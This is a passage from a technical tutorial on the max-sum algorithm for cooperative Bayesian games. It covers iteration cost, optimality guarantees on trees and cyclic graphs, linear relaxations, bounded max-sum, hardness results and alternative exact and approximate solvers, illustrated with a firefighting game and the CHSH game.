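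We can stop when no message changes by more than a small threshold. On graphs with cycles this may never happen, so in practice a run also needs a maximum number of iterations. Farinelli and colleagues observed three outcomes on such graphs: the messages and the chosen actions both settle, the actions settle while the messages keep changing slightly, or both keep cycling.

If the decoded policy keeps changing, the last one may not be the best. Kok and Vlassis found that max-sum could reach a good joint action and then lose it. They therefore compute the value of the decoded choice after each iteration and replace the stored answer only when the new one is better. This takes little computation because it needs one table entry per factor. It also makes max-sum an anytime algorithm, meaning that we can stop it at any point and have an answer, which never gets worse with more time.

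*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) still uses this version of max-sum to choose joint actions inside a planner for large teams. It normalises by subtracting the average, keeps the best joint action found, and stops when the messages barely change.

Another safeguard is to run the whole procedure several times and keep the best policy. The runs must differ, for example in their random message order or random starting messages, because parallel updates that start from zero give the same result every time.

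### The cost of one iteration

Let m be the number of actions a variable can take, k the largest number of variables in a factor, l the largest number of factors connected to a variable, and F the number of factors. The factor graph has at most F·k edges, and each carries one message in each direction.

To make a variable's message, we add up at most l − 1 lists of m numbers, which takes on the order of m·l steps. Over all edges this comes to

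F · k · m · l

To make a factor's message, we go through the factor's table, which has up to m^k entries, and add the numbers from k − 1 incoming messages to each entry. This takes on the order of k·m^k steps, and over all edges

F · k² · m^k

The sum of these two is at most of order m^k · k² · l · F, the bound that Oliehoek and colleagues derive.

In the agent-type graph, m is |A|, the maximum number of actions per agent, and k is the largest scope size. If each agent has at most |Θ| types, F is at most ρ·|Θ|^k and l is at most ρ*·|Θ|^(k−1), where ρ is the number of local payoff functions and ρ* is the largest number of them that any one agent takes part in.

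Multiplying these together gives the cost of one iteration:

O(|A|^k · k² · ρ · ρ* · |Θ|^(2k−1))

The exponent on the number of types is 2k − 1 because F contributes k and l contributes k − 1.

For payoffs between pairs of agents (k = 2), doubling the number of actions multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling the number of types multiplies it by 8. The number of agents affects the bound only through ρ and ρ*. In a row of agents, ρ* stays at 2 and ρ grows by one with each agent, so the bound grows linearly. If every pair of agents shares a payoff function, ρ grows with the square of the team size and ρ* grows in proportion to the team size, so the bound grows with the cube. The bound is polynomial in the numbers of actions, types and agents, but exponential in the scope size k. With four actions and four types, going from k = 2 to k = 3 multiplies the bound by 144, even if ρ and ρ* stay the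 same.

For the row of ten agents with four actions and four types each, the formula gives an upper bound of 16 × 4 × 9 × 2 × 64 = 73,728. The algorithm does only about 12,000 additions, because the formula multiplies two quantities that the algorithm adds. On the agent graph for the same team, the factors' messages alone would need about 1.2 million table look-ups per iteration. The team has about 10²⁴ joint policies.

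We can also speed up the variables' messages by computing each variable's belief once, then subtracting the message that came from the factor we are sending to. The time to compute each variable's message then no longer depends on l, and nearly all of the computation goes into the factors' messages.

These figures are for a single iteration. On a graph with cycles, nobody can predict whether max-sum will converge or how many iterations it will need, so Oliehoek and colleagues set a maximum number beforehand. If the numbers of iterations and restarts are fixed and k is held constant, the total time is polynomial in the numbers of agents, actions and types. This is consistent with the problem being NP-hard, because max-sum may not find the best policy.

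### Who does the computing

In a cooperative Bayesian game, max-sum belongs to the planning phase. The messages are numbers in the planner's memory, and the agents exchange nothing.

The graph shows why max-sum should compute the joint policy before play begins. In the firefighting game, 1F and 1N both send messages, but in any actual play agent 1 either sees flames or does not. To decide what agent 1 should do on seeing flames, the algorithm needs messages that depend on what agent 2 would do, which depends in turn on what agent 1 would do on seeing none.

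Max-sum works differently in distributed constraint optimisation (DCOP), where the agents actually send the messages to each other. Each agent controls a variable, and together they try to maximise a sum of local terms, usually without private information. In the system built by Farinelli and colleagues, each wireless sensor handles one variable for its own state and one factor for its own payoff, which depends on its state and its neighbours' states. The sensor recomputes its messages whenever a new one arrives by radio, and it can read off its currently preferred state at any time.

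They illustrate this with three devices in a line that must each choose one of two colours, trying to differ from their neighbours. The first device slightly prefers one colour, and the second and third slightly prefer the other. After each device has updated once, in turn, the second has its preferred colour and the first and third have the opposite one, so the third has given up its own preference to avoid a clash.

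This arrangement suits devices with little memory, such as theirs with 8 kilobytes, because each message is only as long as the list of possible states. If devices move or their payoffs change, they keep exchanging messages and adjust their choices. Keeping the best joint action found so far is harder, because no device knows the team's total payoff. In the distributed version by Kok and Vlassis, the agents occasionally fix their current actions and add up their payoffs along a tree that connects them all. The total then travels back down the tree, and each agent stores its action if the total is the highest so far.

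The planner of Galesloot and colleagues falls between these two cases. Its agents send their observations to a central controller during the task, and the controller runs max-sum many times before each joint action. Because the controller has everyone's observations, it chooses only one action per agent for the current situation, so its graph has one variable per agent instead of one per type.

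## When is the policy it returns guaranteed to be the best?

The guarantee depends mainly on the shape of the graph. On a tree, max-sum always finds the best joint policy. On a graph with one cycle, it finds the best policy if it converges. Agent-type graphs usually have many cycles, and on these a converged policy is guaranteed to be better than only some of the other policies. Modified versions of the algorithm can prove that their policy is the best or bound how far it falls short, but for some games the bound is loose.

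### Trees

On a tree, the final belief b_x(a) is the highest value of any joint policy that takes action a at variable x. Fixing x at a and removing it splits the tree into separate pieces, one behind each factor that touched x. The pieces share no variables, so we can maximise each one alone and add the results. The belief is the sum of the messages from these factors, so we only need to show that each message r_{f→x}(a) is the highest total of the piece behind f.

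A variable at the outer edge of the tree that touches only one factor sends that factor zeros, which is correct because nothing lies behind the variable. Suppose a factor f is sending a message to one of its variables, and the messages from further out are already correct. For each of f's other variables y, the message q_{y→f}(a_y) is the sum of the best totals of the pieces beyond y when y takes action a_y. The pieces beyond different variables are separate, so adding these numbers to f's own contribution and maximising over the other variables' actions, as the formula for the factor's message does, gives the best total behind f. Repeating this step inwards from the edge proves the claim for every message. Two sweeps, one inwards and one back out, compute all the messages.

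If every variable has a single action with the highest belief, those actions together form the best joint policy. If some beliefs are tied, fixing the choices one after another still gives a best policy on a tree.

An agent-type graph is a tree, or several separate trees, only when the agents' information has a special form. For example, if agent 1 always knows everything agent 2 knows, each type of agent 1 occurs with only one type of agent 2, so each of agent 1's action variables connects to a single factor. The graph then splits into stars, and max-sum is exact for any number of types. Cycles appear when each agent knows something the other does not.

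### One cycle

The agent-type graph of the firefighting game has exactly one cycle. For such graphs, Yair Weiss (2000) and David Forney and colleagues (2001) showed that max-sum either converges to the best assignment or oscillates forever. *Beyond Trees* (Zivan, Lev and Galiki, 2020) restates the result and the condition that determines which outcome occurs.

The explanation uses a computation tree, which is the graph unrolled over time. The root is the variable whose belief we want. Below it we attach copies of its factors, then copies of those factors' other variables, and so on, adding a layer for each round of messages and never going straight back along an edge. *Convergent and Correct Message Passing Schemes for Optimization Problems over Graphical Models* (Ruozzi and Tatikonda, 2010) states as a lemma that the belief at any iteration is exactly right for the computation tree. Max-sum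 therefore always solves some tree correctly, but that tree contains many copies of each variable, and the copies can take different actions.

For a single cycle, the computation tree is a chain that winds around the cycle repeatedly. On a long chain, the best assignment settles into the repeating pattern with the highest average value per lap. If every copy of a variable takes the same action in that pattern, the pattern is a joint policy and must be the best one. If the copies differ, the decoded actions keep changing.

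We can check this in the firefighting game, where the best joint policy earns 3.100 on every lap. Suppose agent 1 instead alternates between staying and leaving when it sees flames. On one lap it stays in the FF factor and leaves in the FN factor, for a total of 0.248 + 0.632 + 1.770 + 0.471 = 3.121, which is the value the firefighters would get by pooling their information. On the next lap it leaves in FF and stays in FN, for a total of 0.207 + 0.632 + 1.770 + 0.450 = 3.059. The average is 3.090, so the consistent policy earns more. The theorem therefore guarantees the policy that the run in the last section reached, but not the sizes of the belief gaps, which happened to be exact in that game.

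The theorem also assumes that the final beliefs have no ties. The CHSH game, which also has four variables and four factors in one cycle, shows why. Its four joint types each have probability ¼, and the pair wins with equal answers on three of them and with different answers on the fourth. If the messages start at zero, the best entry for either answer is ¼ in every factor, so the messages are the same for both answers, settle immediately, and leave every belief tied. Breaking the ties at random is equally likely to give a policy that wins 75% of the time or one that wins 25% of the time. The best pattern on the chain repeats every two laps. Each answer is reversed after one lap and restored after two, and the pair wins at every factor. This pattern averages 1.00 per lap, which no joint policy can reach.

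### Many cycles

Once two linked agents have three types each, the single-cycle theorem no longer applies unless some joint types are impossible. Weiss and Freeman proved a weaker guarantee in *On the optimality of solutions of the max-product belief propagation algorithm*, for any graph whose factors each join two variables. If max-sum has converged without ties, no change to the actions of a set of variables can raise the total, provided that those variables and the factors between them form only separate trees and single cycles.

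The proof relies on the computation tree having the same local structure as the original graph everywhere except at its outermost layer. If we attach the converged messages there, the best assignment for the tree repeats the converged actions. If changing a tree-shaped set of variables improved the original total, the same change would improve the tree's total, because the computation tree contains a copy of that set with identical neighbours. This contradicts the converged actions being the best for the tree. For a set that forms a cycle, the computation tree contains a chain that follows the cycle any number of times. The gain grows with each lap while any loss at the two ends of the chain stays fixed, so a long enough chain gives the same contradiction.

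No factor in an agent-type graph contains two variables of the same agent, so one agent's action variables form separate one-node trees. This means that a converged policy without ties is an equilibrium for the team. The same is true when factors have larger scopes. Ruozzi and Tatikonda show that, whatever the size of the factors, changing any one variable of a converged, untied solution can't improve it. Changing several of an agent's actions together can't improve it either, because no factor contains more than one of them and the effects of the changes add up.

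With payoffs between pairs of agents, the guarantee goes beyond equilibrium to cover changing one agent's whole policy together with one action of its partner, or two actions of each. For example, max-sum can't settle on the worse of two meeting places, although that plan is an equilibrium. For the two firefighters with four types and four actions each, a converged policy is certain to be at least as good as 9,402 of the 65,535 other joint policies, or about 14%. When agents are in a row, the guarantee covers changing the whole policy of every second agent at once. With ten such agents, these changes alone cover about 1.1 trillion joint policies, a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ that exist.

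In practice, the converged answers may be better than the theorem guarantees. Weiss and Freeman ran the algorithm on a three-by-three grid of variables, and it found the best assignment in 99% of runs and the second best in the rest. A greedy method that changed one variable at a time found the best in 44%. But the grid is small, and the theorem gives no guarantee for runs that don't converge.

Zivan and colleagues tried to extend the single-cycle argument to graphs with several cycles, where message values grow so rapidly that the earliest messages dominate the later ones. They work with costs, so the best assignment has the lowest total. They use backtrack cost trees to trace a number in a message back to the table entries that were added to produce it, counting how often each occurs. Each tree implies an action for every copy of every variable it contains. They argue that heavy enough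 damping makes the influence of the early iterations fade. If the trees that remain are consistent, meaning that all copies of a variable take the same action, max-sum converges to the best assignment.

The condition is hard to use because we generally can't tell in advance whether the trees will be consistent. Zivan and colleagues prove that they are for one family of graphs, called adjacent symmetric cycles. These graphs are made from a tree whose factors each join two variables by splitting every factor into two equal halves, so that each linked pair of variables forms a small cycle. Max-sum is already exact on the original tree, so the result doesn't let us solve any new games, though it may help to explain why splitting and damping work well together. It also doesn't apply to a typical agent-type graph, where the cycles overlap heavily.

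The amount of damping also matters. One of their examples has three variables in a row, with both factors split, and the lowest possible cost is 130. Without damping, max-sum does not converge on this problem. With λ = 0.3, it settles on an assignment that costs 132, and with λ = 0.7, it finds the best one after 23 iterations. The two assignments differ in all three variables, so switching between them involves both cycles at once, which is just outside the changes that Weiss and Freeman's theorem covers.

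### An exact answer or small tables

If the agents themselves form a tree, max-sum on the agent graph is exact, but the tables grow exponentially with the number of types. For one linked pair of agents with four actions each:

| Types per agent | Entries, agent graph | Entries, agent-type graph | Independent cycles, agent-type graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 1 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | 9 |
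| 6 | 16,777,216 | 576 | 25 |
| 8 | 4,294,967,296 | 1,024 | 49 |

With four types, solving the row of ten agents exactly needs about 1.2 million table look-ups, which take a computer well under a second, so there is little reason to accept an approximate answer. With eight types, the same row would need nine tables of 4.3 billion entries each. The agent-type graph remains small, but with three or more types it has several cycles per linked pair, and the policy is guaranteed to beat only the alternatives described above.

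If the agents form a single cycle, the single-cycle theorem applies to the agent graph. In denser teams the agent graph also has many cycles, so moving to it strengthens the guarantee but does not make the result exact. Weiss and Freeman's theorem then rules out any improvement from changing the whole policies of any set of agents who form trees or single cycles.

### Upper bounds from a linear relaxation

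We can also guarantee that a policy is the best by showing that its value reaches an upper limit on the value of every joint policy. A linear relaxation provides such a limit. For each factor, we choose probabilities for its joint actions instead of picking one. Factors that share a variable must assign the same probability to any given action of that variable. The limit is the maximum expected total under these rules, which we can find in polynomial time by solving a linear program.

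In the relaxed problem for two agents, the pair may correlate its actions in any way at each joint type, provided that each agent's chance of taking an action depends only on its own type. Every joint policy satisfies this condition, so the relaxed value is never below the best policy's value. In the firefighting game both values are 3.10, so the relaxation is tight. In the CHSH game the pair always wins under the relaxation but wins only 75% of the time with the best policy.

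Globerson and Jaakkola's *Fixing Max-Product* turns the relaxation into a message-passing algorithm. In its simplest version, for factors that join two variables, the new message to a variable is half the ordinary max-sum message minus half the sum of the messages that the variable receives from its other neighbours. Each update lowers an upper bound on the best value or leaves it unchanged, so the bound always converges. If every final belief has a single best action, the decoded policy is the best one. Even when some beliefs are tied, no policy can beat the best one decoded so far by more than the gap between its value and the bound.

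With two actions per variable, the method solves the relaxation exactly. With more actions it can stop at a bound that is too high, although in tests on ten-by-ten grids it nearly always reached the relaxed optimum. The tests also included 97 protein design problems, on which ordinary max-product converged only 11% of the time. *Convergence of Some Convex Message Passing Algorithms to a Fixed Point* later settled whether the messages converge as well as the bound, which earlier proofs had left open for several related methods.

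Related methods keep the max-sum form but weight the factors. *MAP estimation via agreement on trees* derives the weights from a collection of trees that together cover the graph. Ruozzi and Tatikonda derive them by imagining each factor split into identical pieces. They prove that if the weights are positive and add up to at most 1 at every variable, any converged result without ties is the best assignment. Ordinary max-sum gives every factor weight 1. In a game between two agents with four types each, every variable touches four factors, so giving each factor a weight of ¼ would meet the condition. Ruozzi and Tatikonda also give an update order that makes the associated bound converge.

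The price of these guarantees is that the answer may be full of ties. Weiss, Yanover and Meltzer (2012), in *MAP Estimation, Linear Programming and Belief Propagation with Convex Free Energies*, tested ordinary max-product and three weighted versions on 100 random three-by-three grids. The results depended on the relaxation:

| Solution of the relaxation | Share of grids | Weighted versions | Ordinary max-product |
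|---|---|---|---|
| One definite value for every variable | 53% | Best assignment, with proof | Best assignment, without proof |
| Definite for some variables only | 11% | Ties at the others | Did not converge in 8 of 11 cases |
| Definite for no variable | 36% | Ties everywhere | Never converged |

The weighted versions always converged, but on the last group they did not help find the best assignment. When only some variables were tied, Weiss and colleagues could sometimes still find a provably best assignment by solving the tied part exactly and checking that it fitted the rest. This worked for about 92% of 370 problems of predicting how a protein's side chains fold, and for about 2% of 96 protein design problems, which have hundreds of options per variable.

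Ties like these come from frustrated cycles, where each factor's preferred pairs of actions cannot all hold at once. The CHSH game is a small example. Ruozzi and Tatikonda explain why reweighting can't remove the problem. Joining two copies of the game with crossed connections turns its four variables into a ring of eight. Every node has the same neighbourhood as before, so message passing can't distinguish the two graphs. But on the larger ring the players can win at every factor. A method whose untied answers are always optimal must be right on both graphs, so it can't return an untied answer for the CHSH game.

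Convergence is easier to guarantee than optimality. *Convex Combination Belief Propagation* (Grim and Felzenszwalb, 2021) averages the incoming messages and shrinks them slightly at each step, so on any graph the messages converge to the same values from every starting point. But the resulting beliefs are only approximate, so convergence doesn't guarantee anything about the quality of the policy.

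### Two actions and perfect graphs

Some games with many cycles have a tight relaxation. Suppose each agent has two actions and each factor joins two variables. In every factor of the firefighting game, the two entries in which exactly one agent leaves have a larger sum than the other two. In the FF factor, for instance, the sums are 0.239 + 0.248 = 0.487 and 0.207 + 0.210 = 0.417. If we swap the names of agent 2's actions, the entries with matching names have the larger sum in every factor. Finding the best policy is then a minimum-cut problem, which has fast exact algorithms. Globerson and Jaakkola list minimum cut among the problems for which the relaxation is always exact.

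This would remain true if the firefighters had a hundred types each. Whatever they see, the two sums differ by the probability of the joint type, because sending both agents to house 2 earns 3, while two separate fires would earn 4. The game is easy because when one agent leaves, leaving always becomes less attractive to the other. In the CHSH game, three factors reward equal answers and one rewards different answers, and no renaming of the answers makes all four reward the same thing.

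Tony Jebara extended such results in 2009 to problems whose graph of conflicting choices is perfect. In a perfect graph, the number of colours needed to give neighbours different colours in any part of the graph equals the size of that part's largest group of mutual neighbours. Oliehoek and colleagues mention his result as a possible route to guarantees for cooperative Bayesian games but did not pursue it.

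### Bounded max-sum

When neither the graph nor the payoffs have a convenient form, we can remove edges until the graph is a tree, solve the tree exactly and calculate how much payoff the removal could have lost. Rogers, Farinelli and colleagues developed this method for DCOPs in *Bounded Approximate Decentralised Coordination via the Max-Sum Algorithm* (2010). Each edge's weight is the largest difference that its variable can make to its factor's value, across all values of the factor's other variables. To form the tree, the algorithm removes edges with the smallest possible total weight.

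These are the edge weights in the firefighting game:

| Factor | Edge to agent 1's action | Edge to agent 2's action |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| FN | 0.129 | 0.288 |
| NF | 0.369 | 0.128 |
| NN | 1.161 | 1.152 |

Removing one edge breaks the cycle, so we remove the edge with the smallest weight, which joins FF to agent 2's action on seeing flames. We replace the FF table by its worst case over that action, which is 0.207 if agent 1 leaves and 0.210 if it stays. On the resulting tree, max-sum returns the policy in which both agents go to the neighbouring houses when they see flames. This policy's value on the tree is 0.207 + 0.471 + 0.632 + 1.770 = 3.080, which equals its true value.

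No joint policy can be worth more than its value on the tree plus the weight of the removed edge, so the best policy is worth at most 3.080 + 0.038 = 3.118. Even if the optimum is unknown, this bound puts 3.080 within about 1.2% of it. The true shortfall is 0.02, or about 0.6%. The bound is slightly tighter than the pooled value of 3.121, but the linear relaxation gives the optimum, 3.10, exactly.

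The bound loosens as the graph gains cycles, because more edges must be removed and each adds its weight to the bound. Two linked agents with four types each have 32 edges, of which at least 9 must be removed. A row of ten such agents has 288 edges, of which 105 must be removed. In tests on a version of graph colouring, Rogers and colleagues report solutions typically within 95% of the optimum, but the typical guaranteed ratio was 1.23, which guarantees only about 81%. For mobile sensors, their method found solutions guaranteed to be within 2% of the optimum. The size of the guarantee depends on the problem, and the user learns it only after running the algorithm.

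### Why no fast method can promise an arbitrarily small error

A better algorithm would keep the error within a limit chosen in advance and run in time polynomial in the number of types. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest that this is impossible. They point out that exact elimination on an agent-type graph must handle at least as many variables at once as an agent has types, and they cite Johan Kwisthout's 2011 results on how hard it is to approximate the most probable state of a Bayesian network.

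A direct argument leads to the same conclusion. Like Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof, it starts from the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible on pairs of true-or-false variables. Here each of the m conditions requires at least one of two statements to hold, such as "x is true or y is false". We can turn the problem into a game in which two agents each have one type per variable and answer true or false. For each condition, there is a joint type in which each agent receives one of the condition's two variables, and the payoff is 1 if their answers satisfy the condition. For each variable, there is another joint type in which both agents receive it, and the payoff for equal answers is the number of conditions that mention the variable. All these joint types are equally likely.

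If the agents disagree about a variable, agent 2 can adopt agent 1's answer without lowering the value, because the payoff for agreement is at least as large as anything lost on the conditions. The best policy therefore gives the best truth values. The agreement payoffs add up to 2m, and at least three quarters of the m conditions can always hold together, so a policy within 1% of the best value would satisfy at least 96% of the largest possible number of conditions. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 21/22 of that number, about 95.5%, is NP-hard.

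Unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of types can guarantee a policy whose value is within 1% of the best for every cooperative Bayesian game, even with two agents and two actions each.

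## What other ways are there to solve the same problem?

Every alternative to max-sum also has drawbacks. Variable elimination, branch and bound, weighted constraint solvers and integer programming always find the best joint policy if they finish, but their running time can grow exponentially. Alternating maximisation, the cross-entropy method and the continuation method avoid at least some of that growth, but may return a poor policy.

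### Variable elimination

Variable elimination removes the variables of a factor graph one at a time. To remove a variable, we add up all the factors that contain it. For each combination of actions of the other variables in those factors, we record the removed variable's best action and the total it achieves. The recorded totals form a new factor, which replaces the old ones. After this forward pass has removed every variable, a backward pass goes through them in reverse order and looks up the action recorded for each one.

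We can run it on the agent-type graph of the two-firefighter game. The variable 1F, agent 1's action on seeing flames, appears in the factors FF and FN. Removing it gives a new factor over agent 2's two variables:

| 2F | 2N | Total if 1F leaves | Total if 1F stays | New factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays | stays | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.710 |
| leaves | stays | 0.678 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| stays | leaves | 0.422 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
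| leaves | leaves | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.560 |

We remove 1N in the same way. Staying is its best action in all four rows, with totals of 2.340, 2.402, 1.778 and 1.840. Adding the two new factors gives 3.050, 3.100, 2.300 and 2.400, the best values attainable with each of agent 2's four policies. Next we remove 2F, which should leave regardless of what 2N does, and then 2N, which should stay. In the backward pass, 2N stays, 2F leaves, 1N stays, and 1F stays because that is its best action in the second row of the table. This is the policy worth 3.10.

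The cycle in the graph causes no problem because the new factor keeps 2F and 2N together in one table, whereas a max-sum message covers only one variable.

The time and memory needed depend on the induced width w, the largest number of variables in any new factor, which is 2 here. With A actions per variable, a new factor has up to A^w entries, and filling it means examining up to A^(w+1) combinations. The width depends on the order in which variables are removed. If one variable shares a factor with each of ten others, removing it first creates a table over all ten, while removing the others first creates tables over one variable each. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so planners use rules of thumb, such as removing next the variable that gives the smallest new table. Unlike max-sum, variable elimination produces no policy until it finishes.

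### Why type independence helps it so little

The agent-type graph has small factors, but elimination soon creates large ones. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the induced width is at least

w ≥ (k − 1) · |Θ_min|

where k is the largest scope size and |Θ_min| is the smallest number of types that any agent has.

For the proof, take a local payoff function with k agents in its scope, and consider the first variable connected to one of its factors that elimination removes. This variable is the action of some agent i for one of its types. That type can occur with any combination of the other agents' types, and each combination has its own factor, so the variable shares a factor with every action variable of the other k − 1 agents. None of those variables has been removed yet, so the new factor contains them all, with at least |Θ_min| for each of the k − 1 agents.

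The tables thus grow exponentially with the number of types, whatever the order. (The proof needs a factor for every combination of types. If many joint types are impossible, the width can be smaller.)

For two linked agents with T types each, the bound is exact. Removing all of agent 1's variables first creates tables over agent 2's T variables, with one entry for each of agent 2's policies. In effect, the method tries every policy of one agent and works out the other's best response. The game with two actions and twenty types per agent has about 1.1 trillion joint policies, but elimination needs tables of only about a million entries. At forty types per agent, though, the tables reach 1.1 trillion entries.

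In a row of agents, even this saving disappears. After agent 1's variables have been removed, agent 2's T variables all share a factor. Removing one of them creates a table over agent 2's other T − 1 variables and agent 3's T variables, or 2T − 1 in all. With four or more agents, no elimination order does better. On the agent graph, elimination removes agent 2's whole policy in one step and leaves a table over only agent 3's policies. With four actions and four types, the new tables have 4⁷ = 16,384 entries on the agent-type graph and 4⁴ = 256 on the agent graph, but both graphs require checking at least 65,536 combinations per interior agent. Oliehoek and colleagues show the same difference with three firefighters who have two types each. Removing variables from left to right creates a table over three actions on the agent-type graph, but over only one policy, a pair of actions, on the agent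 graph.

### Branch and bound

*Heuristic Search for Identical Payoff Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2010) presents an exact search called BaGaBaB (Bayesian game branch and bound). It goes through the joint types in a chosen order and picks a joint action for each. Each pick fixes the actions of the types involved, and later picks must keep those actions.

For each partly specified policy, the search computes an optimistic estimate. It adds up the contributions of the joint types already decided, then adds the largest contribution each undecided joint type could make given the actions fixed so far, as though the agents could pool their information from that point on. The estimate can't be too low, because the choices it allows include every way of completing the policy.

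In the firefighting game, suppose the search starts with the joint type FF. The table shows the estimate for each choice, and next to it a simpler one that ignores consistency:

| Agent 1, agent 2 on seeing flames | Simple estimate | Consistent estimate | Best value actually attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave, stay | 3.112 | 3.050 | 3.050 |
| leave, leave | 3.080 | 3.080 | 3.080 |
| stay, stay | 3.083 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
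| stay, leave | 3.121 | 3.100 | 3.100 |

The search always extends the partial policy with the highest estimate, which here is the one in the last row. At FN, agent 1's action is already fixed, and the estimate remains 3.100 if agent 2 stays on seeing no flames but falls to 2.400 if it leaves. At NF, having agent 1 stay completes a policy worth 3.100. No other partial policy has an estimate above 3.080, so the search discards the others without extending them, and the completed policy is provably the best.

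With the simple estimate, the search would also have to open the first row. That row's value of 3.112 is calculated with agent 2 going to house 3 at NF, although agent 2 has already committed to staying when it sees flames. The simple estimate takes constant time to update, while the consistent one requires another pass over the undecided joint types.

The order of the joint types also affects how much searching is needed. One rule starts with the joint type whose best and worst contributions differ most, which is NN in this game. The estimate is then 3.121 if both agents stay and at most 2.400 for any other choice, so the first decision removes most of the search. Another rule picks joint types that share no individual types, such as FF followed by NN. Two decisions then settle the whole policy, but each has four options, so the search tree is wide.

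Pruning works only when the estimates are close to the true values. In the CHSH game, the estimate stays at 1.00 along the most promising branches and falls to 0.75 only when the last action is fixed. Each undecided joint type can add an overestimate, so the estimates tend to loosen as the number of types grows. In the worst case, the search is no better than trying every joint policy. It also makes no use of independence between agents. Extending one partial policy with the consistent estimate can take on the order of |Θ|ⁿ · |A|²ⁿ steps. With three actions and three types per agent, that is about 530,000 steps for four agents and 282 billion for eight.

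### Weighted constraint solvers

We can also turn a cooperative Bayesian game into a weighted constraint problem, where we choose values for a set of variables to minimize the total penalty from small tables. Each penalty is the shortfall of a contribution from the largest contribution in the same factor. In the firefighting game, the value of a joint policy is then 3.121 minus its total penalty. In 2010, Akshat Kumar and Shlomo Zilberstein used a weighted constraint solver on a step of planning over time that amounts to a cooperative Bayesian game.

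These solvers also use branch and bound, but they get their estimates by moving costs between tables without changing any policy's total cost. In the NF table, if agent 2 stays when it sees flames, the cost is at least 0.062 whatever agent 1 does. We can subtract 0.062 from the two entries in which agent 2 stays and add it to the two FF entries in which agent 2 stays. Every FF entry in which agent 1 leaves then costs at least 0.041. In the FN table, if agent 1 stays when it sees flames, the cost is at least 0.021. So whichever action agent 1 takes when it sees flames, the cost is at least 0.021, and no policy can be worth more than 3.121 − 0.021 = 3.100. For this game, that estimate is enough to prove the answer without any search.

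Max-sum passed the same 0.062 from NF to FF in its second iteration. Unlike max-sum, the constraint solver subtracts the amount from one table when it adds it to another, so it never counts a cost twice, and its result is a valid bound even on a graph with many cycles.

Kumar and Zilberstein's solver moves costs using a rule called EDAC. Oliehoek and colleagues note that this rule helps only when there are two agents, because the solver has one table per joint type and each table involves every agent. On an agent-type graph whose payoffs link pairs of agents, every table has two variables regardless of team size, so this restriction should not apply.

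### Integer programming

We can also write the game as an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver. Let x(θᵢ, aᵢ) be 1 if agent i takes action aᵢ for type θᵢ, and 0 otherwise. For each type, the x variables must add up to 1. The value is the sum of the contributions, each multiplied by the x variables of the actions that produce it. These products make the sum non-concave, so a solver that climbs uphill can stop at a local maximum.

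Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, replace each product with a new variable y, one for each joint action at each joint type. This makes the objective linear, and linear equations relate the y variables to the x variables. In the firefighting game, the y variables for all outcomes in which agent 1 leaves when it sees flames must add up to 2x, because that type occurs in two joint types. They developed the method for decisions over several steps, and the one-shot game is a simple case.

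The solver first lets every x take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound. If some x is fractional in the solution, the solver creates one problem with that x set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. It drops any problem whose bound is no higher than the value of the best policy found so far. It only needs to branch on the x variables, since whole-number x values determine the y values.

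This last step requires a limit of 1 on each y, which the 2007 paper leaves out when it allows fractional y variables. Without the limit, the firefighting program could give weights of 2 to FF and NN and 0 to the other two joint types, for an impossible value of 4.036. The journal version, *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), includes the limit and uses it to prove that the program is exact.

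Even with the limit, these equations give a loose bound. When the x variables can be fractional, the firefighting program reaches at least 3.465, more than the 3.121 that the agents could earn by pooling their information. Writing a separate set of equations for each joint type gives the linear relaxation described in the last section, whose bound is exactly 3.10. That relaxation needs more equations, so the choice is between solving many small linear programs and solving fewer, larger ones. Aras and colleagues partly make up for the loose bound by adding the pooled value to the program as an upper limit.

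The 2014 paper also derives a smaller program for two agents. The best joint policy is an equilibrium, so each action either goes unused or has no regret. An action's regret is the payoff an agent would lose by taking it instead of its best action. The program expresses this condition and searches for the equilibrium with the highest value. With two agents, the expected payoff of an action is linear in the partner's x variables, so the program needs no y variables. With three or more agents, the expected payoff contains products of the partners' x variables, and this program becomes larger than the original.

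Gurobi, a commercial solver, can now maximise sums of products of two variables directly, so a planner with two agents could enter the value formula as it stands. It uses spatial branch and bound, which cuts the ranges of the variables into pieces and bounds the products on each piece. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses Gurobi 12.0 and the solver KNITRO 14.2 to find equilibria of games with several players. Finding an equilibrium isn't enough for a team, so the planner would have to maximise the value instead.

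### Alternating maximisation

Alternating maximisation starts with a random joint policy and improves one agent's policy at a time. While the others' policies stay fixed, the agent picks the action with the highest total contribution for each of its types. The agents take turns until nobody can improve. Each update takes little computation because the agent can treat its types separately. The value never falls and there are finitely many joint policies, so if agents change actions only for a strict gain, the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

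In the firefighting game that is enough, because the only equilibrium is the best policy. But suppose two agents with no private information each choose place A or place B:

| Agent 1 ↓ / Agent 2 → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |

If both agents start at B, agent 1 compares 2 for staying with 0 for moving to A, and stays. Agent 2 does the same, so the method stops at a value of 2. Max-sum finds the better place because the factor graph is a tree. The factor's message to each agent is 3 for A and 2 for B, so both choose A after one iteration.

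Restarting from random policies helps in this small game, because half of all starts lead to A. It helps much less when there are many types. Suppose both agents see the same signal, which has twenty equally likely values, and play this game whichever value they see. Alternating maximisation chooses actions for each value separately, so a random start has about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to A for all twenty. The factor graph is twenty separate trees, so max-sum still needs only one iteration.

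The loss can be arbitrarily large, since the method would still stop at 2 if we replaced the 3 with 300. Oliehoek and colleagues mention a constructed starting point, due to Randy Cogill and Sanjay Lall, that does give a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as agents are added. Another remedy is to improve small groups of agents together. Updating both agents at once solves the example, but it requires searching their joint policies.

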